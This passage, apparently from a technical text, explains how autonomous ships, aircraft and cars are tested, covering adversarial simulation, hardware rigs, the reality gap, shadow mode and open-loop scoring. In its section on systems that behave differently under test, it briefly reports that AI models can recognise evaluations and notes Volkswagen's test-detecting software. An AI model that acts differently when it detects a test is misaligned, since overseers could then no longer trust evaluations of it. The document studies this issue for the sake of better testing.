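Sitorus and colleagues applied this to a simulated ship with a simple avoidance system. When the system predicts a dangerously close approach, it halves the throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. It responds to only one ship at a time, the one it scores as most dangerous, so its designers knew in advance that two ships at once might make it fail. An earlier version of the method, with a single adversary, had found near misses but no collisions.

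The new version controls two adversary ships. Steering them directly tends to make them swerve constantly towards their target, so the learning program chooses waypoints instead. Each adversary can receive up to five waypoints, can turn at most 30 degrees at each, and must keep moving towards its destination. The program trained on 100 starting situations from a traffic generator made by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships.

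Over five training runs, the adversaries caused a collision in an average of 66.8% of the situations. Each run took an average of more than five days on 64 processor cores. In some of the remaining situations, no collision was possible because the adversaries were too slow or started too far away.

That percentage is not an accident rate, because the scoring rewards the adversaries for steering an interception course, which merchant ships do not do, and its probability model covers only how sharply the adversaries change direction. The program was also tested on the same 100 situations it had trained on, which weakens the paper's claim that the program's skill carries over to new encounters. The paper attributes part of the result to giving the program a memory of earlier observations. Without memory it averaged 65.2%, but individual runs ranged from 58% to 71%, so five runs are too few to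 show that memory helped.

When the researchers reversed the avoidance turn from starboard to port, the trained adversaries' success fell from 68% to 19%. After further training against both versions, the adversaries reached 55%. Much of the apparent improvement in safety had come from testing with adversaries that had learned to exploit a starboard turn. Engineers who reuse an old stress test on new software therefore need to retrain the adversaries before they compare the scores.

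All these methods need many runs, and DNV rents out computing for them. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes a project with a long-line fishing vessel. The control software runs in its supplier's cloud, so the supplier can keep its code on its own machines, and the simulated vessel runs in DNV's cloud. Engineers can start many copies of the software, each connected to its own simulated vessel, and vary the situations automatically. DNV does not say how many faults this uncovered, and tests on rented servers cannot reveal faults in the ship's actual control computer.

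### Real hardware, simulated flight

Aircraft engineers look for hardware faults with a rig called an iron bird. NASA used one for its F-8 research jet, which first flew in 1972 with a digital computer between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. The rig was a grounded F-8 with working hydraulics and actuators. The flight computer's commands moved the actuators, while another computer calculated how the aircraft would have responded and generated the next sensor readings. Such a rig can expose a sluggish actuator or a connector wired backwards, faults that a purely simulated aircraft would not have.

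However, when engineers replace a part of the rig with a model, the simulated part behaves only as they modelled it. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of a fault in a part that the main rig had simulated. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board's report (Lions, 1996), traces the fault and the testing decisions in detail.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measured its angles and velocities. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, which aligned the unit before launch, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although it served no purpose then on Ariane 5. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large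 to fit. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one, running identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Before the flight, engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the whole mission at a dedicated facility. The simulations included many real components, but software modules replaced the two inertial units. Those modules did not contain the faulty alignment routine, so neither more runs nor a better search would have exposed the fault.

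The project originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but it dropped this plan in 1992 for reasons the board accepted as technically valid. The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for checking navigation accuracy. The units worked in 1-millisecond cycles, while the facility worked in 6-millisecond cycles. Only a model could imitate certain failures. The units had also supposedly passed their own tests already, though those tests had never used the Ariane 5 trajectory.

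The board found that including the real units in tests of the whole system could have revealed the fault, and it thought the project should have accepted less precision to do so. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to use real equipment in system tests wherever possible and to run real trajectories through the units' electronics.

Boeing's Starliner capsule had related trouble on its uncrewed first flight in December 2019. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), an error in the mission clock kept the guidance software from timing the burn meant to put the capsule into its planned orbit. The thrusters fired excessively and used up much of the propellant, and ten of them failed. NASA and Boeing jointly reviewed this coding error, a second one, and a loss of radio contact.

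Boeing said in early 2020 that its testers had stopped a joint test with the rocket at the moment of separation, before a missed burn could have alerted them to a wrong clock. The second error was in the software for discarding the service module, which carries the main engines. Boeing had tested that software with an emulator instead of the real propulsion controller. This explanation comes from the company, so it carries less weight than the findings of the Ariane board. NASA and Boeing ended the review with 80 recommendations.

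### Measuring whether a simulator deserves belief

The difference between a simulator and the real world is called the reality gap. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving*, list lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users among its sources. Engineers measure the gap by carrying out the same manoeuvre in the simulator and in the real world and comparing the results.

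For the ferry, they might set a speed of 12 knots, order 20 degrees of rudder and record the heading every few seconds. They then give the simulator the same speed, wind and rudder orders. A common summary of the difference is the root-mean-square error, √[(1/N) Σ (simulated − real)²], which weights large errors more heavily than small ones. If the simulated heading is wrong by 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 degrees in five successive readings, the result is about 2.8 degrees. The individual errors are more informative than the summary, because an error that keeps growing suggests that the simulated ferry turns at the wrong rate. A turn rate that is wrong by 0.1 degrees per second puts the heading off by 1 degree after ten seconds and 30 degrees after five minutes.

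For this comparison, the engineers should replay the recorded rudder orders without running the avoidance software. If the software were steering, it would order more rudder when the simulated hull responded sluggishly, and the headings might then agree closely even though the hull model was wrong.

A second comparison should include the software and measure whatever the safety argument relies on. If the owner requires a passing distance of 300 metres, and the simulator has overstated it by up to 40 metres in paired trials, a simulated result of 330 metres does not show that the ferry meets the requirement, because the real distance could be 290 metres. Real crossings also vary, so engineers need several runs both in the simulator and on the water to tell errors in the model from the effects of wind. They also need to check the model against different trials from those used to adjust its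 coefficients, since a model can be made to fit almost any single set of trials.

Trials establish a simulator's credibility only for the range of conditions they covered. A simulator checked between 8 and 14 knots will still produce a precise result at 18, but that result may be wrong. The inertial software on Ariane 5 had an excellent record, but only on the slower trajectories of Ariane 4. For the same reason, European approval rules for driverless vehicles call for manufacturers to assess the credibility of their simulation tools. Simulator errors also affect estimates of what software would have done if a human had not taken over.

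### From Sim2Sea's simulator to a real boat

Cui and colleagues trained software entirely in simulation, then put it on a real boat to test how well the simulation carried over. In simulation, the software reached its destination without a collision in 93% of runs along a coastline with fish farms and 90% of runs into a small port, compared with 70% and 67% for a conventional collision-avoidance method. The software's percentages are consistent with 28 and 27 successes in 30 runs per setting, ten for each of three trained versions. With 30 runs, 28 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 78% to 99%.

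The 17-ton boat had twin jets and travelled at a fixed 10 knots. The software chose a new heading once a second, or about every five metres. An ordinary controller converted each heading into throttle and rudder signals, and an operator in the cabin could take over at any time. The boat completed both routes smoothly and without a collision.

To find out why it worked, the researchers also sent out two weakened versions. One, trained without domain randomisation, steered with rapid oscillations. Domain randomisation varies the simulated currents, sensor readings and commands so that software does not depend on one exact set of conditions. The other version used only the current observation, without a history of recent ones, and it manoeuvred erratically and collided. A boat keeps turning after its rudder is centred, and a single observation does not show how fast the turn is building up or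 dying away.

The trial is good evidence that the full version could control a real hull in real currents. It is weaker evidence that it could avoid real obstacles, because the coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only on the boat's computer. The only real obstacles were vessels that appeared on AIS. The weakened version's collisions were therefore presumably with virtual objects. The paper also does not measure the reality gap. It shows the tracks from the sea trials but gives no figures for the difference between simulated and real paths, and no success rate at sea to compare with the 93% and 90%. The simulator's accuracy at 20 knots, or with human-steered ships close by, is still unknown.

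### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen deliberately made its diesel cars' behaviour depend on test conditions, whereas the oscillating boat had come to depend on its simulator by accident. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency disclosed that software in the cars detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On a laboratory's rollers the wheels turn but nobody steers, unlike in ordinary driving. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

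Repeating the laboratory test could never have exposed this discrepancy. It came to light because researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in effect making a paired comparison between road and laboratory results.

AI models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though less well than people could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common.

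A simulated strait contains many cues that it isn't real. Its radar picture may have no clutter, its ships may hold their speed exactly, and every run may start at midnight on 1 January. These cues can affect how navigation software behaves even if it has no intention to deceive, because software trained partly in simulation may have learned to act differently on clean data.

To check the ferry for this, engineers can record all the software's inputs during a real crossing and replay them on the test rig. Apart from any deliberate randomness, the software should issue the same commands as it did on the crossing. If it does not, something else is influencing it, such as the computer's clock or a network address that exists only on the rig. Engineers can then add real radar clutter to a simulated crossing, one element at a time, and see whether the commands change when nothing relevant to safety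 has changed.

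## Running silently on live inputs

In shadow mode, the software runs on live sensor data from a real journey, which avoids the artificial cues of a simulator. But a logged command is hard to judge by itself. If the software commands slightly gentler braking than the driver applies, engineers can't tell from the log whether the car would still have stopped in time.

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt address this by connecting the software to a simulated car that drives alongside the real one and uses the same sensor data. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) traces the method, called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), to a proposal by Wachenfeld and Winner. Wang developed and implemented it as a doctoral project, described in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021). The real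 car can have a human driver or an automated one, such as the predecessor of the software under test. The driver and the software under test make their decisions at the same time and independently.

### Giving the virtual car its own viewpoint

The virtual car soon moves away from the real car's position because it brakes a little earlier or steers a little wider, but the sensors still measure everything from the real car. Wang therefore applies a coordinate transformation, which recalculates where each detected object is relative to the virtual car.

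In its basic form, the calculation is p′ = R(p − d). Here p is the object's position relative to the real car, d is the virtual car's position relative to the real car, and R is a rotation that corrects for any difference in heading. Suppose the real car detects a parked van 40 metres straight ahead, while the virtual car is 5 metres further back and half a metre to the left. Subtracting d puts the van 45 metres ahead of the virtual car and half a metre to its right, so the virtual car would hit it if it drove straight on. If the virtual car also points two degrees further left than the real one, the rotation puts the van about 2.1 metres to the right, and the virtual car would just miss it. A two-degree heading error could therefore change whether the calculation shows a collision.

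The program also has to convert speeds. If the real car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the virtual car at 13, the parked van approaches the virtual car at 13.

This only works for objects that the real car's sensors have detected. If a bus hides a cyclist from the real car, the cyclist is also missing from the virtual car's data, even if the virtual car would have a clear view. The calculation also starts from a list of detected objects because camera images are harder to shift sideways. Engineers can therefore test the software's decisions from the virtual car's position, but they can test its object detection only from the real car's position.

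### Lifetime and birth cycle

Other drivers react only to the real car, so the recorded traffic becomes less realistic for the virtual car as the two drift apart. Wang limits this drift with two settings. The lifetime is how long a virtual car runs before the program discards it. The birth cycle is how often the program starts a new one, in the simplest case from the real car's current position and speed.

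If each virtual car runs for five seconds and a new one starts every second, five are running at any moment, and each needs its own share of the computer. Starting a new car only every eight seconds saves computing power, but then nothing is tested for three seconds of each cycle.

A short lifetime can also hide slow errors. If the software lets the car drift sideways by 10 centimetres per second, a car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the line after 8.5 seconds. With a lifetime of five seconds, no virtual car gets that far, and each replacement starts in the middle of the lane again. Engineers could still find this error by looking for a steady drift to one side across many virtual cars.

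The right lifetime also depends on the machine. Many dangerous moments on a road develop within a few seconds. The ferry from the earlier examples needs about a minute to turn 30 degrees and several more to pass behind the cargo ship. A virtual ferry would have to run for all of that time, while the cargo ship responded to the real ferry.

### Scoring the danger

A program that runs several virtual cars needs an automatic way to tell when one of them is in danger. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) uses a number called a criticality index, which the program calculates during the drive.

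The most familiar measure of this kind is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. If a virtual car is 16 metres behind a slower one and closing at 8 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. It is also two seconds at a gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, but the second collision is easier to avoid because it requires less braking. If the car in front holds its speed, the virtual car has to decelerate by at least v²/(2x) to avoid hitting it, where v is the closing speed and x is the gap. This is 2 metres per second squared in the first case and 1 in the second.

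Wang, Popp and Winner (2022), in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*, build a measure on this idea. They calculate the braking needed to avoid a collision and the sideways acceleration needed to swerve around the obstacle, and use the smaller of the two as the danger score. A car that starts with no sideways motion needs a sideways acceleration of 2y/t² to swerve, where y is the distance it must move sideways and t is the time to collision. Moving 1.8 metres in two seconds requires 0.9 metres per second squared. The first car above therefore scores 0.9 if the next lane is free, and 2 if another vehicle occupies it.

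The formula also accounts for the delay before the brakes act. During a half-second delay, the gap shrinks from 16 metres to 12, and the braking needed rises from 2 to about 2.7 metres per second squared. A car on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 or 9.

When the researchers applied the measure to recordings of real motorway traffic, it had higher precision and recall than time to collision, meaning that a larger share of the moments it flagged were critical and it found a larger share of the critical moments. This is a good reason to prefer it on motorways, but the recordings provide no evidence about how it handles the pedestrians and crossing traffic on city streets.

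### Triggers

A trigger is a rule for choosing which moments to save. Weber and colleagues describe an earlier form of VAAFO in which a program compares the path the software would take with the path of the human-driven car. If the two positions differ by more than a set distance, the moment goes on to further checks. The threshold is a compromise, because a human driver may take a bend half a metre wider for no particular reason, but the same difference can determine whether a car hits a cyclist.

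The software and the human may also disagree because the software misperceives the road. For example, it might mistake a radar reflection from a metal cover in the road for a stopped car and choose to brake while the human drives on. Braking would be sensible if there were a stopped car, so the error is in the sensing. VAAFO includes a step that corrects the recorded perception data before anyone judges the decision.

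In *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations*, Winner, Xiong and Wang (2021) make this correction after the drive, when later measurements are available. They use one method to decide whether an object was really there and another to estimate its position and speed. The first is a tracker that weighs which measurements belong to which object and estimates the probability that the object exists. The metal cover produces a few readings and disappears as the car drives over it, so its probability falls. A pedestrian whom the sensors first detect at 20 metres and then follow steadily for four seconds was probably there at 30 metres too. The second method is a smoother, which works backwards through the recording and uses later measurements to improve earlier estimates of position and speed.

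The researchers then use the corrected picture to assess danger from the inverse of time to collision and the remaining sideways distance. They report that the correction greatly reduces uncertainty about which objects exist. However, it needs later measurements, which a car doesn't have while the event is happening.

The version by Wang and colleagues triggers on the criticality index during the drive. This is faster and suits customers' cars, which can't upload all their data for analysis. But the index relies on what the sensors detect at the time, including objects that later analysis would have removed.

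Reviewers still have to discard some events by hand. In an example from Weber and colleagues, a virtual car appears to hit another road user, who had no reason to react to it in the recording. They also point out that a collection of saved events is probably valid only for the software running at the time. A new version would disagree with the driver at other moments, which the car never saved, so even a large collection of old events can't fully test it.

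Engineers can also trigger on novelty. Fraunhofer IESE's *Flyer Runtime Scenario Identification* promotes autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress their input and reconstruct it. A network trained on ordinary traffic reconstructs it well, so a poor reconstruction suggests something new. Engineers don't have to list in advance what counts as unusual. However, novelty is not the same as danger. A carnival float may be new to the network but harmless, while tailgating is dangerous and very common.

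### The ring buffer

A trigger usually fires after the cause of the event has passed. Wang and colleagues note that when the time to collision reaches its lowest value, the most critical part of the encounter is already over. The car therefore has to keep a recording of the recent past at all times.

A ring buffer records continuously in a fixed amount of memory. When it is full, each new second of data overwrites the oldest. When a trigger fires, the program copies the buffer's contents to permanent storage and usually adds the next few seconds.

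Video fills such a memory quickly. The *EDGAR* van's eight roof cameras can produce 7.4 gigabits per second, so 30 seconds of uncompressed video takes up 28 gigabytes, and an hour takes up 3.3 terabytes. A list of 100 detected objects, with 20 numbers per object and ten updates per second, takes up only 2.4 megabytes for the same 30 seconds. But if only the list is saved, it won't include a pedestrian the software overlooked, and nobody can check the images later to find the mistake.

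The buffer also has to hold a long enough recording. Suppose the software chooses the wrong lane 20 seconds before a junction and has to brake hard when the lane ends. A ten-second recording would show the braking but not the mistake. If a second trigger fires while the computer is still copying the first event, a badly designed buffer could also overwrite part of either event. Overlapping triggers are most likely in dense, difficult traffic, where recordings are most valuable.

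### What the Darmstadt trials found

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the complete method on two simulated cases and one real-world case. The triggers identified critical situations while the virtual car was running. The three cases show that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence of how many dangerous situations the triggers would miss in a year of driving.

*Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger studies that the group then ran. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality" and concerns dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. An "unknown unsafe scenario" is a dangerous situation that nobody had thought to include in the tests.

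In the first study, researchers tested a program that finds lane markings in camera images. The program only reports where the lines are and doesn't steer, so its output can be checked directly. The researchers gave it adversarial images, generated from an existing dataset to provoke mistakes, and their measures identified the cases where it failed. This is evidence that the measures recognise failures, but it doesn't tell us how often the program fails on an ordinary road, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult images.

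In the second study, the researchers staged outdoor pedestrian crossings with different degrees of danger. They ran several virtual cars at once from different starting states, so a single real crossing could test several slightly different approaches. This revealed dangerous situations that they had not planned, particularly ones involving false objects. For example, if the sensors report a pedestrian at the kerb who isn't there, a car in the middle of the lane may drive past without reacting, while a virtual car that starts a little faster or closer to the kerb may brake hard.

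These trials also partly fill a gap, since in 2021 Weber and colleagues knew of no version of VAAFO for city traffic. But staged crossings are much simpler than a busy street, and the participants knew a test was under way.

### Tesla's fleet

Tesla has used shadow mode on a far larger scale, in cars it has already sold. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, including eight cameras. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told reporters that the software would run in shadow mode whenever it wasn't driving. The company would count the accidents the software would have prevented and those it would have caused, and could show regulators the result.

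The new cars at first lacked some features that Tesla's older cars had, including automatic emergency braking. Tesla said it would check these features over millions of miles of real driving before turning them on. For about six months, emergency braking on the new hardware ran only in shadow mode, so the software could predict an imminent crash but would not apply the brakes. Tesla began to switch the function on in late April 2017, initially only for speeds up to 28 miles per hour. That same week, the magazine *Consumer Reports* had lowered its ratings of two Tesla models because the feature was missing.

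Emergency braking suits shadow mode unusually well. The software orders it rarely, and a false alarm usually becomes clear within a few seconds. If the software would have braked hard on an open motorway and the driver carried on without trouble, the order was almost certainly wrong. It is much harder to show that an order would have helped, because most drivers about to hit something brake by themselves. A false emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, so there was good reason to test first, but during the delay owners drove without a protection that the older cars provided.

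In April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company trained software to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Cars in the fleet sent back recordings of such moments. Each recording showed what the other car did next, so a program could go back a second or two and label the earlier images automatically. Tesla trained a network on these examples and ran it in shadow mode, and the cars sent back cases where it missed a cut-in or predicted one that didn't happen. Tesla retrained the network on these mistakes and repeated the process until it was satisfied, then let the predictions influence the driving.

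Shadow mode is better for testing predictions, such as whether another car will cut in, than for judging steering commands. Whether the car cuts in mostly doesn't depend on what the software would have done, so the prediction can be scored against what happened.

The most detailed figures date from June 2021, when Karpathy described how Tesla had prepared to stop using radar. His team had written 221 triggers and gone through seven rounds of shadow testing and retraining in about four months. The resulting dataset held a million ten-second videos and took up 1.5 petabytes. One trigger fired when radar and cameras disagreed, others when a detected object flickered in and out of view or when the software calculated that the car in front was braking sharply and the driver did not brake.

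The dataset contains about 2,800 hours of driving, a tiny part of what the fleet drove in that time. The triggers therefore determined almost everything the engineers learned from the fleet. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* treats such a cycle of collection and retraining as a way to deal with situations that are each very rare. A small, well-chosen sample suits that purpose, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the software makes mistakes, because the triggers selected every recording.

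In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that the fleet could supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and that the company still used triggers to find the rare cases. In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla had begun robotaxi rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car. Tesla has never published the count of prevented and caused accidents that Musk described in 2016. It also hasn't published how far its cars have driven in shadow mode, its trigger thresholds, or how many of the saved events turned out to be errors. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that shadow mode helps Tesla improve its software, but they can't check what it shows about safety.

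### Controllers without aircraft

In air traffic management, the same term refers to a test that usually includes people. Controllers at the new equipment watch the live traffic and make decisions about it, while other controllers direct the aircraft using the existing equipment.

SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership behind Europe's air traffic research programme, describes a trial of a remote tower, where controllers watch an airport on screens instead of through a window. Over three weeks, twelve Swedish controllers at a centre in Malmö monitored all the everyday air and ground traffic at Ängelholm airport, 100 kilometres away. They worked in daylight, at dawn and in darkness, in clear weather and under low-visibility procedures.

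The controllers' first comment was that the "Image is now pretty impressive". The Dutch supervisory authority, which also took part, was more critical and found several things to improve, including the strong contrast between ground and sky and the view towards the sun.

The trial could show whether people can follow real traffic on the screens in varied light, but not how well they would control it, because no pilot acted on their decisions. If a controller in shadow mode overlooks an aircraft, its pilot doesn't call back more urgently. The participants also knew that nobody's safety depended on them, which may have made them less attentive than usual, or helped them perform better because they were more relaxed. Three weeks of everyday traffic at one airport are unlikely to include an emergency.

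A second project tested the "flight object", a shared record of each flight that every control centre can read and update. When a flight crosses a border, the centres on both sides need the same information about its route and height. *Flight Information Exchange*, an entry in the European Union's research database, CORDIS, requires the centres to show in shadow mode that they can process all the live radar data, flight plans and weather reports quickly and reliably enough, with no direct effect on traffic. The entry also calls for live trials, which do affect traffic and so need safety and security work beforehand.

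The project, PJ27, planned shadow-mode trials with the air navigation organisations of Germany, France and Italy and with EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. According to CORDIS, controllers would use the new system to hand flights over to one another and practise what to do when it failed. The only difference from real operations would be that their clearances, the instructions that permit a pilot to climb or turn, would not go to the aircraft.

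If a controller in the trial clears a flight to climb to 36,000 feet while the controller in charge keeps it at 34,000, the new system passes a planned climb to the next centre, but the radar shows level flight. The participants can copy the real controller's clearances, in which case they are no longer testing their own decisions, or they can let the plan diverge from the radar. Either way, the trial can provide good evidence that the centres exchange records correctly under a real traffic load, but little evidence about whether controllers using the new system would keep aircraft safely apart.

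The project has the further stated aim of using the demonstration as the last validation step before deployment, to prove that the concept is ready. The call for live trials in the database suggests that shadow mode alone was not meant to provide that proof.

### What triggers miss

A trigger that compares the software's decisions with a human's finds only disagreements. If a car passes much too close to an unlit cyclist at night, the trigger can flag the event when the software noticed the cyclist and the driver didn't, but not when both missed the cyclist.

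| Human driver | Software | What the log shows | Does a trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the cyclist and steers away | Detects nothing | The two paths differ | Yes, if they differ by enough |
| Sees nothing | Detects the cyclist and steers away | The two paths differ | Yes, if they differ by enough |
| Sees the cyclist and passes too close | Detects the cyclist and passes too close | The paths agree, but the danger score is high | Only with a trigger on danger |
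| Sees nothing | Detects nothing | An empty road and two matching paths | No |

The third row shows why it helps to score danger as well as compare paths. But some errors that the driver and the software share produce no danger score. If a driver habitually rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the software learned from people who drive that way, both will roll through. A trigger that checks traffic rules would catch this, if the software recognises the sign.

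In the last row, the program calculates the danger from a list that doesn't contain the cyclist, so the score is zero. A collision would set off other sensors, but a near miss would leave no record, and engineers hope to learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt.

Darkness, rain and low sun affect both eyes and cameras, so people and software don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose the software fails to detect 5% of unlit cyclists and human drivers fail to see 2%. If these failures were independent, both would miss one cyclist in a thousand, and disagreements could reveal 98% of the software's misses. If both miss the same 1.5% of cyclists, disagreements reveal at most 70%, and the engineers cannot tell from the log that the other 30% exist.

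Weber and colleagues find a related weakness in VAAFO and similar methods, which all rely on a single car's sensors to establish what really happened. Correction with hindsight helps when the sensors detect an object late, because the program can then work out where the object was earlier, but it can't recover an object that the sensors never detected. Weber and colleagues propose recording junctions from drones, which observe all the traffic from above, and suggest that engineers could record from the drone and the car in parallel. The remote-tower trial had a similar advantage, because the controllers in Ängelholm's own tower could see the airfield directly. If they had noted an aircraft that nobody in Malmö spotted, the comparison would have revealed the miss.

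Adding a different kind of sensor to a vehicle serves the same purpose. Tesla's trigger for disagreements between radar and cameras could find objects that both the driver and the cameras had missed, and a car without radar can't make that comparison. For the ferry, a radar on the shore could record every vessel in the strait, including small boats that the ferry's own radar loses among the waves.

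Engineers can also save moments at random, without a trigger, and ask people to review the images. If reviewers find an undetected cyclist in 3 of 10,000 random clips, and the triggers had saved none of the three, the engineers know that their triggers have a gap. This method is slow and expensive, and it still misses anything the camera didn't capture.

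## Judging actions that were never taken

A trigger can find the moments when the software would have acted differently from the human driver. To judge the software's action, engineers need to know how it would have turned out. The recording can't show this, because everyone in it was reacting to what the human did. This is the open-loop problem, the main weakness of shadow mode.

### A collision that would not have happened

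In a hypothetical recording, a human drives a car at a steady 20 metres per second with another car 12 metres behind. The silent software decides to brake at 3 metres per second squared, but the human doesn't brake. After t seconds, the virtual car is ½ × 3 × t² metres behind the real one, which is 1.5 metres after one second, 6 after two and 13.5 after three. The following car doesn't slow down in the recording, because the real car ahead of it didn't. After about 2.8 seconds it hits the back of the virtual car, and the program records a collision.

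A real driver would have seen the brake lights. If the follower had reacted after one second and braked at 5 metres per second squared, the gap would never have fallen below about 8 metres.

Engineers can't solve this by ignoring rear-end collisions, because replay can also hide danger. Suppose a human driver on a slip road indicates early, and a driver on the motorway eases off to make room. The software would have indicated two seconds later. In the replay the gap is still there, although the motorway driver might not have made room without the early signal.

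Even competent human driving can score poorly when it is replayed in a simulator, because the replay cannot react to other vehicles. HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings, adds extra vehicles in most of its scenarios and steers some of them at the car under test. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replayed the original human drives in HUGSIM. The drives scored 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them, which were not there for the recorded drivers to avoid.

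### How small errors grow

A shadow log also doesn't show how the software's errors would build up, because every decision in it starts from a position that the human driver reached. If the software tends to steer slightly too far right, the log shows a slightly wrong steering command, but the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane. If the software were driving, its next decision would start a few centimetres further right. Software trained to imitate people has had few examples of a badly placed car to learn from, so that decision is likely to be worse, a problem engineers call compounding error.

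A simple calculation shows how fast errors can accumulate. Suppose the software makes T decisions, with a probability ε of a mistake each time it is in a familiar situation. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, and every later decision is wrong. The expected number of wrong decisions is then roughly εT²/2. With ε at 0.001, that is about 5 wrong decisions in 100 and about 19 in 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the errors. If the software recovered immediately from each mistake, it would make only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong decisions on average. A shadow log would show these lower averages whether or not the software could recover, because the human driver keeps the vehicle in familiar situations.

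One way to train software to recover from its mistakes is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The software drives in a simulator, and an expert supplies the correct command for each situation that results. *DriveMLP* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee as J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ Tε, where J measures how well the expert π\* and the software π drive, T is the length of the drive, and ε is the error that remains after this training. The software's shortfall therefore grows at most in proportion to T. Shadow mode can't supply such examples, because the software never gets the car into trouble.

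### Failing at a simple turn

Gao and colleagues measured the difference between planning and driving on one basic manoeuvre, a turn at a junction. They tested end-to-end driving models, which are neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Developers usually compare these models on a benchmark called NAVSIM. The model plans a path for the four seconds after a moment in a recorded drive, and NAVSIM scores that path for safety, progress and comfort. The planned path does not change the recorded traffic or, in NAVSIM's original version, what the model sees next. NAVSIM therefore has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a silent test.

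The researchers collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real drives and had the models steer through each one. They counted a turn as failed if the car left the road, caused a collision, missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. The table lists the four released models with scores on both versions of NAVSIM.

| Driver | NAVSIM score, out of 100 | Turns passed in AlpaSim | Turns passed in Odyssey | Turns passed in HUGSIM |
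|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The same four models successfully planned 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's own example turns, under a stricter rule. Traffic explains little of the difference, since about nine in ten failed turns involved no at-fault collision with another vehicle.

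The percentages depend partly on the simulator. Models did best in the simulator their developers had used, and garage had received extra training in AlpaSim. No developer had used Odyssey, where the best of the four models passed only 41%.

HUGSIM ran each turn from eight starts with slightly different positions, headings and speeds. For most models, between 23% and 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The successful and unsuccessful runs looked much alike until the car entered the junction, where a small heading error either shrank or grew.

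To test whether the heading error caused the failures, the researchers took turns that a model had passed and rotated the simulated car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. When they rotated it in the direction that caused each model the most failures, garage failed 3 of 17 turns, WA-JEPA 14 of 44, and the researchers' own model 5 of 27. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused only one failure in 176 runs. On failed turns, the researchers rotated each planned path to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This fixed 36 of 71 turns, while rotating the path by the same angle in a random direction fixed three.

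This is strong evidence that small errors caused many of the failures. Further evidence comes from comparing the same model in both kinds of test. When garage planned from positions in the AlpaSim recordings, as it would in a silent test, its path strayed more than a metre from the human's within two seconds on 2% to 3% of the images from inside a junction. The figure was 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself.

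Some of the failures may have come from turning the plan into motion. *LaWanle* also reports that a different steering controller halved the number of Odyssey turns that the researchers' model passed. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) explains that a planned path can lie close to the human's and score well, yet contain points that the controller has difficulty following. No controller has to follow the path in shadow mode, so this fault also stays hidden.

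The researchers' own model began as openpilot, open-source software that keeps a car in its lane and was not designed for turns at junctions. Training on human drives raised its success rate in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%, and DAgger training in the simulator then raised it to 76%. When the researchers left out the training examples from the model's own driving, its success rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points in each of the three simulators.

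### Whether open-loop scores predict driving

The oldest open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human took. It is a poor measure because there is often more than one good path, and it penalizes any that differ from the human's. For example, the ferry's master may slow down for the cargo ship when the software would have turned behind it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this penalty as one of four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

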